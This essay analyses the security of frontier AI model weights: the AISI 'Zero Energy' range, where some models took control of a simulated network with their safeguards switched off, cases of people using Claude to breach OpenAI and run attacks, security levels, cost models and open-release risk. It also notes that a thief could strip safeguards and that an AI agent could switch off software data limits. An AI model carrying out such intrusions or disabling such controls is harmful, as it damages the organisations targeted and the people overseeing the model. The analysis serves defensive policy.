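AISI, the British institute that measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, built a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without instructions on how to do it.

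*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, oldest first.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

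The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed even its simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

Both median costs are below the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur attack. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, so the low cost doesn't make the attack an amateur one. Someone who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards, so the test is a fair guide to what a stolen copy could do. The next theft might then be cheaper, if the thief used the stolen model to attack other developers.

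Success seems to have depended much more on the model than on luck, since the older model failed every time and the newer ones succeeded in every completed run. Retrying with the older model would probably have helped little. A defence might therefore stop every attempt for months, then fail against nearly every attempt once a better model is available.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limits. Several made the models' task easier than a real attack would be:

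- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Other conditions may have made the test harder for the models. The network was small, with no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems found in real companies. AISI also thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

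For model weights, the test's narrow goal matters at least as much. The models had to take control of the network but didn't have to copy terabytes of data out of it undetected, so the test covers only the first part of a theft.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unreported flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent of each. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, elite. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

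In RAND's 2024 scoring, a ready supply of zero-days was one of states' clearest advantages over criminals. Irregular's results suggest this advantage is shrinking, though the elite challenges may be closer to what a top-tier state can do.

### What the NCSC has seen in real attacks

The NCSC, which handles real attacks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were running software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools.

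Attempting an attack with AI can cost very little. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for a long run on one of its earlier simulated networks. The run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a cheaper model may fail more often.

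The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The AI tools were faster and more thorough than people, learned instantly from their failures and cost little to run at scale. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found "in minutes". A developer with a stray copy of its weights on an old server can therefore rely less on the server's obscurity to protect them.

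Two of the agency's findings favour defenders. The AI tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. Good security practice would also prevent nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. But the agency sees only attacks that somebody notices, so its evidence may leave out quiet state operations.

### The break-in at OpenAI

In September 2026, three security researchers showed that attackers could use cheap AI help to break into OpenAI, a frontier developer. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* says they belong to Hacktron, a small firm in India. Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) reports that the break-in took less than 72 hours.

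Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that three hackers used Claude to combine two flaws in OpenAI's systems and reached employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent under $3,000 on AI use, then told OpenAI about the flaws and received a $6,500 reward.

A company would not normally keep its weights in the accounts or in a code repository, and it is unclear whether the weights were ever at risk. A code repository can still help a thief, because it may show how internal systems connect. This break-in might therefore count as a success by the standard of RAND's feasibility scores.

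The case shows that a few skilled people can now get inside a leading AI company in days, for less than RAND's $10,000 limit for an OC2 operation. It doesn't show that a novice could do the same, because the researchers were professionals. OpenAI's reported security level should stop most OC2 operations, but the levels apply to the weights, and a company can reach SL3 without protecting every employee's chatbot account equally well.

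### How cheap attacks change the decision

These changes affect several terms in the attacker's decision rule. The table starts with the stronger security from the invented example and applies the changes one after another. The sizes of the changes are also invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What AI changes | Chance of success | Attacker's total cost | Break-even value | Result for an attacker with V = 2,000 |
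|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 1,150 | 3,833 | −550 |
| The outlay and the other work given up fall by 90 percent | 0.3 | 655 | 2,183 | −55 |
| Exposure costs 700 instead of 1,000, because lost tools are easier to replace | 0.3 | 475 | 1,583 | +125 |
| The attack is also more likely to succeed | 0.5 | 475 | 950 | +525 |

The developer's defences are the same in every row. By the last row, they deter hardly any more attackers than weak security used to, since the break-even value for weak security was 917. To maintain the same level of protection, a developer has to keep improving its defences, even if its models don't become more valuable.

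In the second row, the attacker is still deterred, but only barely, although hacking has become almost free. The risk of exposure now makes up 600 of the 655 in costs. If AI tools are also noisy, the chance of exposure might rise from 0.6 to 0.9. That would cut the attacker's gain in the last row from 525 to 315, which isn't enough to deter it. But if the developer acted on the noise and brought the chance of success back down to 0.3, the attacker would expect to lose 85. Noise helps the defender mainly when somebody is there to respond to it, and in Zero Energy nobody was there to respond.

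AI also lets more attackers try. If it raised the annual chance of success from zero to half a percent for each of the 200 criminal groups in the earlier example, we should expect one more of them to succeed each year. Most gangs lacked the skill, which a capable agent supplies. The price of hacking tools never put them off, because the prize was so much larger.

It is less clear whether weak attackers gain more than strong ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates, for each, how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the estimated total risk in seven of the nine, and all four factors contributed. AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

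Those estimates are tentative. Human experts supplied them for only one kind of attack, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and their work predates the models that solved Zero Energy. Still, the estimates are a reason to doubt that AI simply makes amateurs as capable as states, because states use AI too.

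### What changes for states

A shortage of first-rate experts holds back a top-tier state more than the price of hacking tools does, and AI may ease that shortage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, asks why states' cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that many people predicted. He answers that attackers couldn't confidently predict what an operation would do, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He argues that the shortage of experts limited them most and that AI will mainly ease that shortage.

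Sulmeyer writes about strategic attacks in general, but his argument may apply even better to weight theft. A thief knows what copying a file will achieve, so the shortage of experts is probably a larger part of what limits theft.

RAND's $1 billion for an OC5 operation would pay 1,000 people $250,000 a year each for four years. If AI agents did the work of half of them at almost no cost, the operation would cost $125 million a year instead of $250 million. Its cost would fall from between a third and two-thirds of what North Korea reportedly spends on cyber operations each year to between a sixth and a third. A country that could barely afford one such operation might then afford two, and a richer one might run dozens instead of a handful.

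This calculation assumes that AI can replace any of the 1,000 people, which overstates what AI can do. AI can plan the work of human agents inside the target and of people who can get into buildings, but it can't supply them. If the number of operations is limited by how many of these people are available, halving the number of hackers each operation needs won't double the number of operations.

One documented campaign does show a spy operation using AI to save labour. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's claim that hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations with little human involvement. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude evidently let the hackers try many targets, but the campaign is weak evidence that it could get them into a well-defended one.

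### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and they have done so on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Large software companies were fixing hundreds in one update. Each fix also removes the flaw from the stockpile of any state that was secretly saving it. Before AI, outsiders uncovered about 6 percent of such a stockpile in a typical year, and the figure is presumably much higher now.

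An organisation can also protect itself by using AI to find mistakes in its own systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

An AI developer is unusually well placed to test its own network with simulated attacks, because it has its best model before anyone else does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, which is trivial for such a company. Attackers who rely on open models have to wait for those models to catch up, which took four to seven months in AISI's earlier measurements. AISI warned, however, that these measurements don't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

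But OpenAI had excellent models of its own in September, and three outsiders using a rival's model still found a way in. Besides finding flaws, the company has to look in the right places, decide which findings matter and make repairs without breaking anything.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders can't yet use AI as freely because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a system may stop the whole company working.

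The timing of events in 2026 is consistent with defenders having started before attackers. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and in early November officials still said they had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. Both statements can be true if attacks have risen by much less than the number of flaws found. It's too early to say which side will stay ahead.

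### Protections that don't depend on hidden flaws

Some defences work even if the attacker can find every flaw in ordinary software. A limit on outgoing data is the best example, because even a better hacker still has to send out two terabytes of weights, less whatever compression saves.

A limit on how much data can leave the network each day becomes more important as break-ins get faster. Suppose a thief used to need 60 days to reach the weights and 20 days to copy them out at 100 gigabytes a day. A developer that took 30 days to detect the intruder and respond would have had plenty of time. If AI cuts the break-in to one day, the whole theft takes 21 days and the developer responds too late. Tightening the limit to 10 gigabytes a day would lengthen the theft to 201 days, again giving the developer enough time. But the limit has to be enforced by simple, dedicated hardware, because an AI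 agent may find a way to switch off a limit that runs as software on the network.

Physical isolation is also fairly robust. However cheap AI agents become, they can't use the internet to reach a machine that isn't connected to it, so the attacker needs an insider or somebody who can enter the building. Those people can be caught and prosecuted, and AI does little to reduce that risk. Isolation is weaker when staff regularly copy updates and other files to the isolated machines, because any of those files might contain malicious code.

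Vetting is the least secure of the three. Software flaws don't affect it, but it depends on telling honest people from dishonest ones, and AI makes deception easier. Murray and colleagues mention low-skilled attackers using AI to write more convincing fraudulent emails, and it could presumably help a false applicant through an interview too. Limiting how many people can reach the weights protects them more reliably, because it works even when the company misjudges someone.

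Cheap attacks therefore most weaken the claims that hacking is expensive and that gangs lack the skill to try. Exposure still has the same diplomatic consequences as long as the victim can identify the attacker, which may become harder if many groups use the same AI tools. The claims that imperfect security delays attackers and keeps most of them out still hold where isolation and data limits support them. Both measures first appear at SL4. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have weaker security than that, so they still rely heavily on protections that AI is making cheaper to defeat.

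## What security costs the developer

Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data cost money and slow research. A developer that accepts that its security will be imperfect still has to decide how much security to put in place.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting researchers at the University of Maryland, proposed a way to answer this in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their model needs four quantities:

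- H: what the company would lose in a successful theft, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one,
- v: the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security,
- z: the extra spending,
- B(z): the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

Without extra spending, the company's expected loss is vH. The net benefit of spending z is

[v − B(z)]H − z

Each additional dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

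Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of formulas for B(z). In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. But Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other formulas meeting Gordon and Loeb's conditions can justify spending a larger share.

Suppose H is $1,800 million and v is 50 percent, so the expected loss is $900 million. Suppose also that spending z million dollars on security lowers the chance of a successful theft to B(z) = v/(1 + z/100), so spending $100 million halves it and spending $200 million cuts it to a third. The developer then does best to spend $200 million, or 22 percent of the original expected loss. This leaves a 17 percent chance of theft and an expected loss of $300 million. Spending another $100 million would reduce the expected loss by only $75 million.

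For the second family, let B(z) = v^(1 + z/100) and keep H at 1,800. The best spending is 264 if v is 50 percent and 507 if v is 90 percent. It falls to zero if v is 99 percent, because when the attacker is almost certain to succeed, the first dollar reduces the expected loss by only 18 cents.

This version of the impossibility argument is respectable. A company facing a top-tier state may save money by not trying to stop it. But the result applies only to that attacker, and the company should still spend heavily against weaker ones. The result also depends on counting only the company's own losses.

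A developer can't use the model to decide how much to spend in practice, because nobody has measured B(z) for the theft of model weights. The model also treats attackers as a fixed hazard, but real attackers switch to an easier route or give up. It is mainly useful here for showing how the right amount to spend changes with the losses.

### When most of the harm falls on others

A company whose model weights are stolen loses some business, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic made possible by the stolen model could lose far more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives this as one of two reasons why market forces won't produce enough security. Its example is a foreign power planting hidden backdoors in AI systems for use in a future war, which wouldn't reduce the developer's peacetime profits.

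The table uses the first formula again, with v at 50 percent, but also includes harm to other people. All amounts are in millions of dollars and, like H, already account for the chance of an attempt.

| Harm to others | Best spending for everyone | Chance of success at that spending | Total expected cost if the company spends 200 | Total expected cost at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 17% | 500 | 500 |
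| 5,400 | 500 | 8% | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| 14,400 | 800 | 6% | 2,900 | 1,700 |

The best amount for the company to spend is 200 in every row, because its own losses are the same in each. In the last row, the best amount for everyone is four times as much. That is 89 percent of the company's own expected loss, so a finance director who knew the 37 percent rule would reject it, and would be right if only the company's finances counted.

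Including harm to others can also reverse the result for the attacker with a 99 percent chance of success. If we count the full 16,200 in the last row, the best spending against that attacker rises from nothing to about 4,750, which cuts its chance of success to 61 percent. Public money can therefore be well spent on security that would not be worth the company's own money.

Nevo's other reason is that companies investing heavily in security fall behind rivals that don't. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, stressed that this was not a careful estimate. If the guess is right, a rival with the same budget that doesn't pay for SL5 has 50% more to spend on everything else. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3,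 and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

One remedy is for governments to pay. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially, and experts consulted for the paper ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among possible priorities. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a security firm that could profit from some of the recommendations. But the case for public money doesn't depend on their judgment, because it follows from the harm that stolen weights could do to others.

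### What the higher levels demand

Money may be the easier part of the price. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes how a company would have to work:

- **Buildings.** Everything connected to the secure network would sit in rooms built to rules adapted from those for American intelligence facilities, with radio shielding, no wireless devices and almost no windows.
- **People.** Only staff with the highest of five private clearance levels could enter these rooms unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.
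- **Code.** Nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights. All code would need testing and a digital signature first.
- **Training.** Each group of machines holding the weights would have to stay in one facility. Staff would carry any transfer above the outgoing data limit on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.
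- **Chips.** AI chips would have to protect the model even when an attacker controlled the computer around them or physically attacked the hardware. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and new security features take years to develop.

The rule on code shows how such measures slow research. Suppose a researcher's experiments take two days each and must run one after another. If testing and signing add a day to each, the researcher completes a third fewer in the same time. A company that slowed down by a third would make eight months' progress in a year, leaving it four months behind a rival that started level and kept its pace. That could eliminate the kind of lead that Brundage described.

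Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to limit this damage. Researchers and AI agents could run untested code in confined environments on the isolated network, away from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also expect a company close to automating AI research to earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Such a company could isolate that model and keep selling access to an older one.

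A developer that pays the full price might still not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a top-tier state. They also say the best available methods for detecting malicious training data are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

### Preparing before the need arises

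Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This first draft, from March 2026, therefore focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation needed to vet staff.

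Nevo proposes a national version of the same idea, a two- to three-year sprint led by the White House. Government agencies would

- check AI companies' code for flaws and rewrite insecure software,
- share protective hardware technology that they have kept to themselves,
- help companies screen staff who work with sensitive systems,
- attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and deception as a hostile state would.

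The most expensive item is a secure data centre. The government would begin with small prototypes that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these prototypes could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would then build full-scale sites, which it would own and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo argues that having these tools ready "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress", because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. This is mostly right. Preparing them would occupy some engineers who could have done other work, but the serious delays begin only when a company moves its research into the secure facility.

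The weights are vulnerable during the switch to stronger security. A company that waits to start the switch until it has a dangerous model could leave the weights exposed for another six months, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. A state that heard about the decision would have good reason to steal the model before the new defences were ready. The company would do better to decide before training, using a forecast of the model's capabilities. Even the target date may be too late, since Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

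### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's handling of its safety policy shows what happens when a company promises more security than it can provide. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards, including protection against weight theft, to specified capability levels, but left the safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined. Many readers understood the policy as a promise to pause if the company couldn't protect those models.

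Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that implied promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests of dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently possible.

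Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security of roughly SL4. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. The company says that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers might set the pace. But if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was well ahead, it would delay its work until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

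The industry-wide recommendation of SL4 falls short of its stated aim, which is that theft shouldn't make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more dangerous. SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic says the right level depends on which attackers remain outside a credible international safety regime, so SL4 could be enough if the top-tier states had joined one, but they haven't.

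The recommendation may also apply soon, if it doesn't already. One way to reach the threshold is for AI research to progress twice as fast as it otherwise would have, with further acceleration likely. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about double, although its baseline may differ from the policy's. Anthropic's reported security is at least one level short of SL4.

During the debate over version 3, some people argued that keeping weights only on servers that could resist attacks by states would halt a company's frontier training for months or years. That estimate is informal, and the length of the delay depends heavily on when construction starts. A company with no secure site would have to wait for buildings and chips, so a delay of years is plausible. A company that had prepared as the SL5 Task Force suggests should need at most six months to move, and could continue some of its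 work during that time.

Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, thinks companies could do much more and that the government should make them. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) also criticises the US government's light-touch approach, arguing that it leaves the country's most advanced AI research vulnerable to theft and sabotage.

Neuberger's view is compatible with much of Anthropic's explanation. One company may be unable to reach SL5 this year, but it can delete spare copies, limit access and finish SL3. A legal requirement would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of tighter security. If it slowed every American developer equally, none would lose ground to another, though all would lose some to foreign rivals. Anthropic's argument about acting alone is therefore a reason to support a common rule, and the company says it wants governments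 to act.

However, a badly designed requirement can backfire. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. A law with the same structure would give every company that incentive. It would work better if someone other than the developer decided when a model had reached the threshold.

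### False assurance

Security can do harm if people trust it too much. If a developer halves the chance of theft and, feeling safer, trains a model whose theft would do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. Governments might make the same mistake by treating a model as safe because its developer has completed a list of SL4 measures.

A company with a good reputation for security can still have documents taken by an employee. In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart said that most people regard Google as a leader in security. Yet one of its engineers left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

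A developer can be overconfident whether its security is strong or weak, so it should test its defences and describe them honestly. The quarterly test attacks Nevo proposes would help, especially because he wants the testers to start some of them with an employee's credentials. Developers can also publish what their defences are not meant to stop, as Anthropic has done. Governments and companies should plan for a theft even at SL4, and shouldn't treat a higher security level as permission to build a more dangerous model.

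### Do secure weights encourage racing?

The other possible harm is that better security for weights makes winning a race to build powerful AI more valuable. Suppose each month of sole possession is worth 10 to a country, and racing costs 100 but raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If the loser can steal the model after three months, winning is worth 30, so racing brings an expected gain of only 15, less than its cost. If the weights stay safe for 24 months, winning is worth 240 and the expected gain is 120, enough to make racing worthwhile.

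The example is coherent, but it applies only if security is good enough to stop a rival superpower. A developer that moves from SL2 to SL3 mainly keeps out criminals, which hardly changes how long a lead over China would last. The objection therefore gives little reason to oppose the improvements companies can make now, though it is a more serious worry about SL5.

Weak security can also encourage racing. A developer that expects a rival to steal its model is under pressure to skip six months of safety tests, because the rival may use those months to overtake it. With secure weights, the developer could use part of its lead to be careful, though it might instead use the whole lead to race further ahead.

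Secure weights would also make it easier to keep an agreement to slow AI development. Two governments that agreed to limit their most capable models would gain little if a third could steal those models and keep developing them. It is unclear which of these effects is stronger, since no country has yet had a frontier model that its rivals knew they couldn't steal. A government paying for SL5 could reduce the danger by seeking such an agreement at the same time.

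### What the law requires

American state laws have begun to cover weight security, mostly by requiring companies to describe what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use cybersecurity practices to keep insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased model weights. The law does not set a required security level. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

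The fine is also far too small to correct the underspending in the Gordon–Loeb example, where the company spends $600 million less than would be best for everyone. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a state's quiet theft might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic groups it with SB 53 as a law that makes developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to reach a particular RAND security level either.

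Just Security considers SB 53's threshold for serious harm reasonable, at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but objects that the law only makes companies report their precautions. It proposes letting regulators test a model and block its release if the risk is unacceptable. That power would do little against theft because a thief can take an unreleased model, so a rule on weight security has to apply as soon as the weights exist.

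Illinois goes further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards for their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. This is closer to what Neuberger wants than a duty to describe safeguards, though how much it changes will depend on how strong the safeguards have to be.

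## What open release adds when theft is possible

A developer that can't fully protect its weights can keep guarding them imperfectly or publish them. Whether the impossibility argument or the cost-raising argument is right depends on how much harm publishing would add. A short formula can express this added harm.

### A formula for the added harm

Suppose actor i would have stolen the weights with chance pᵢ and would do harm hᵢ with them. Here pᵢ covers both whether the actor would have tried and whether it would have succeeded. If the developer publishes the model, the actor does hᵢ. If the developer keeps it closed, the expected harm is pᵢhᵢ. Release adds the difference, (1 − pᵢ)hᵢ, and adding this up over everyone gives

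added harm = Σ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢ

Open release adds no risk only if every actor able to do harm would certainly have stolen the model. If a rival state is certain to steal it, release adds no risk from that state but still adds risk from everyone else.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 223 attackers, using the same invented chances of theft.

| Harm each group can do | Closed, weak security | Closed, strong security | Published | Added to weak security | Added to strong security |
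|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier states 1, others 0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Every group 1 | 22.7 | 2.5 | 223 | 200.3 | 220.5 |
| Top-tier states 100, others 1 | 290 | 210.4 | 520 | 230 | 309.6 |

The impossibility argument is nearly right in the first row, where only top-tier states can do harm. With weak security, release adds just 0.3 to an expected harm of 2.7. In the second row, release raises expected harm to about ten times its level under weak security and about 90 times its level under strong security. The third row treats a top-tier state as 100 times as harmful as a gang, but release still adds 230 to the expected harm under weak security, 200 of it from gangs and lesser states.

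In every row, release adds less harm when security is worse. A developer could therefore make publishing look safer by neglecting security, although the total harm after publication would be the same. A fair comparison assumes the best security the developer could reasonably achieve.

The example also leaves out everyone who would never have attempted a theft. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a release gives the model to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, with no way to exclude any of them. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and post the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. If 100,000 such people each did a thousandth as much harm as a gang, release would add as much harm as another 100 gangs.

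On the other hand, some of the 200 gangs couldn't do much with a frontier model, so their hᵢ would be small. Tse and colleagues think the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Adding up harms also overstates the total when a disaster can happen only once. Suppose the danger is a single pandemic, and each group with the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of causing it. With the same chances of theft, the risk is 2.5 percent under strong security, 20 percent under weak security and 89 percent after release. The first hundred groups add much more to that risk than the second hundred, so release adds less risk if many dangerous groups already have the model.

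### A theft next year and a download today

The formula treats a theft next year as equivalent to a download today. Suppose instead that the harm a thief could do halves every six months, as the value of a stolen model did in the earlier formula. If the theft takes d months, release adds

(1 − pᵢ × 2^(−d/6))hᵢ

For a state with a 90 percent chance of stealing the weights, release adds 10 percent of hᵢ if the theft would have been immediate, 36 percent if it would have taken three months, and 78 percent if it would have taken a year. So even if the only concern is one rival state that is very likely to succeed, release adds little only if the theft would also have been quick.

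For harms that don't shrink this way, such as those from a pathogen, getting the model earlier matters only if defences would have improved in the meantime.

Publication has one advantage over secret theft. Everyone knows about it, so defenders can test their own systems against the published model, whereas a state that has quietly stolen one may surprise them. But a developer can also give defenders access without publishing the weights.

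### Publishing can't be undone

Waiting is valuable when a developer is unsure how dangerous its model is, because it can still publish the model later but can't take it back after publishing it.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it now brings benefits worth 50, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm worth 300. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300, or 15. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefits to 40, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 40, or 36.

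The weights might leak to the public during that year. If the chance of a leak is t, and we ignore any benefits from the leaked copy, waiting is worth 36 − 30t, which is better than publishing now if t is below 70 percent. In the earlier example where top-tier states were careful with stolen copies, the chance of a public leak within a year was 4 percent with strong security and 92 percent with weak security. Good security therefore helps make waiting worthwhile, even if it can't stop a top-tier state.

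Securing copies of a public model has no value, as RAND noted, so publishing a model gives up all the protection the developer has paid for, including protection that works well against criminals. RAND thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing an open model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. Developers also can't make people install a safer version. Attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

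A staged release gives a developer longer to decide against publishing a model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.AI's servers, and only then did the company publish the weights. The stages gave defenders time, but the published model could still cause harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

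### Marginal risk

The reasoning behind the formula predates the dispute over stolen weights. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the effect of publishing AI research depends on "counterfactual possession", meaning how far attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge anyway. They might obtain it, for example, by stealing the weights, distilling the model or training their own.

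Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a similar idea under the name "marginal risk". They meant the additional risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. To assess it, an analyst should

1. identify the threat and who might carry it out,
2. describe the risk that exists without open models,
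3. describe the existing defences,
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk,
5. consider how easily defences could adapt,
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, but a considerable one from models that make fake sexual images of real people. The first finding quickly became dated. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. By November 2026, Britain's NCSC was reporting that attackers had used cheap open models to find and exploit weaknesses.

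The US government adopted the same approach in 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared the risks of open models with those of closed models and other technologies. NTIA considered whether to restrict, monitor or promote open weights, and its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restrictions for the time being. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* summarises the monitoring plan, which included measuring how long open models take to match closed ones and leaving room for later restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

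AI companies have since applied the idea to their own precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust a model's security level if publicly available models with weaker security had similar abilities.

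This is sensible if the other model's weights are free to download. The European Union's code of practice similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download. But "publicly available" could also include a closed model that anyone can use, and a poorly guarded closed model is very different from a published one. A competitor's weak security is a poor reason for a developer to weaken its own, because doing so would let more groups steal a model. Suppose a competitor has an equally capable model with the weak security of the earlier example. If our developer keeps its own security strong, we should expect about 23 groups to steal at least one of the two models, compared with about 37 if it lowers its security to match, assuming that the attempts are independent.

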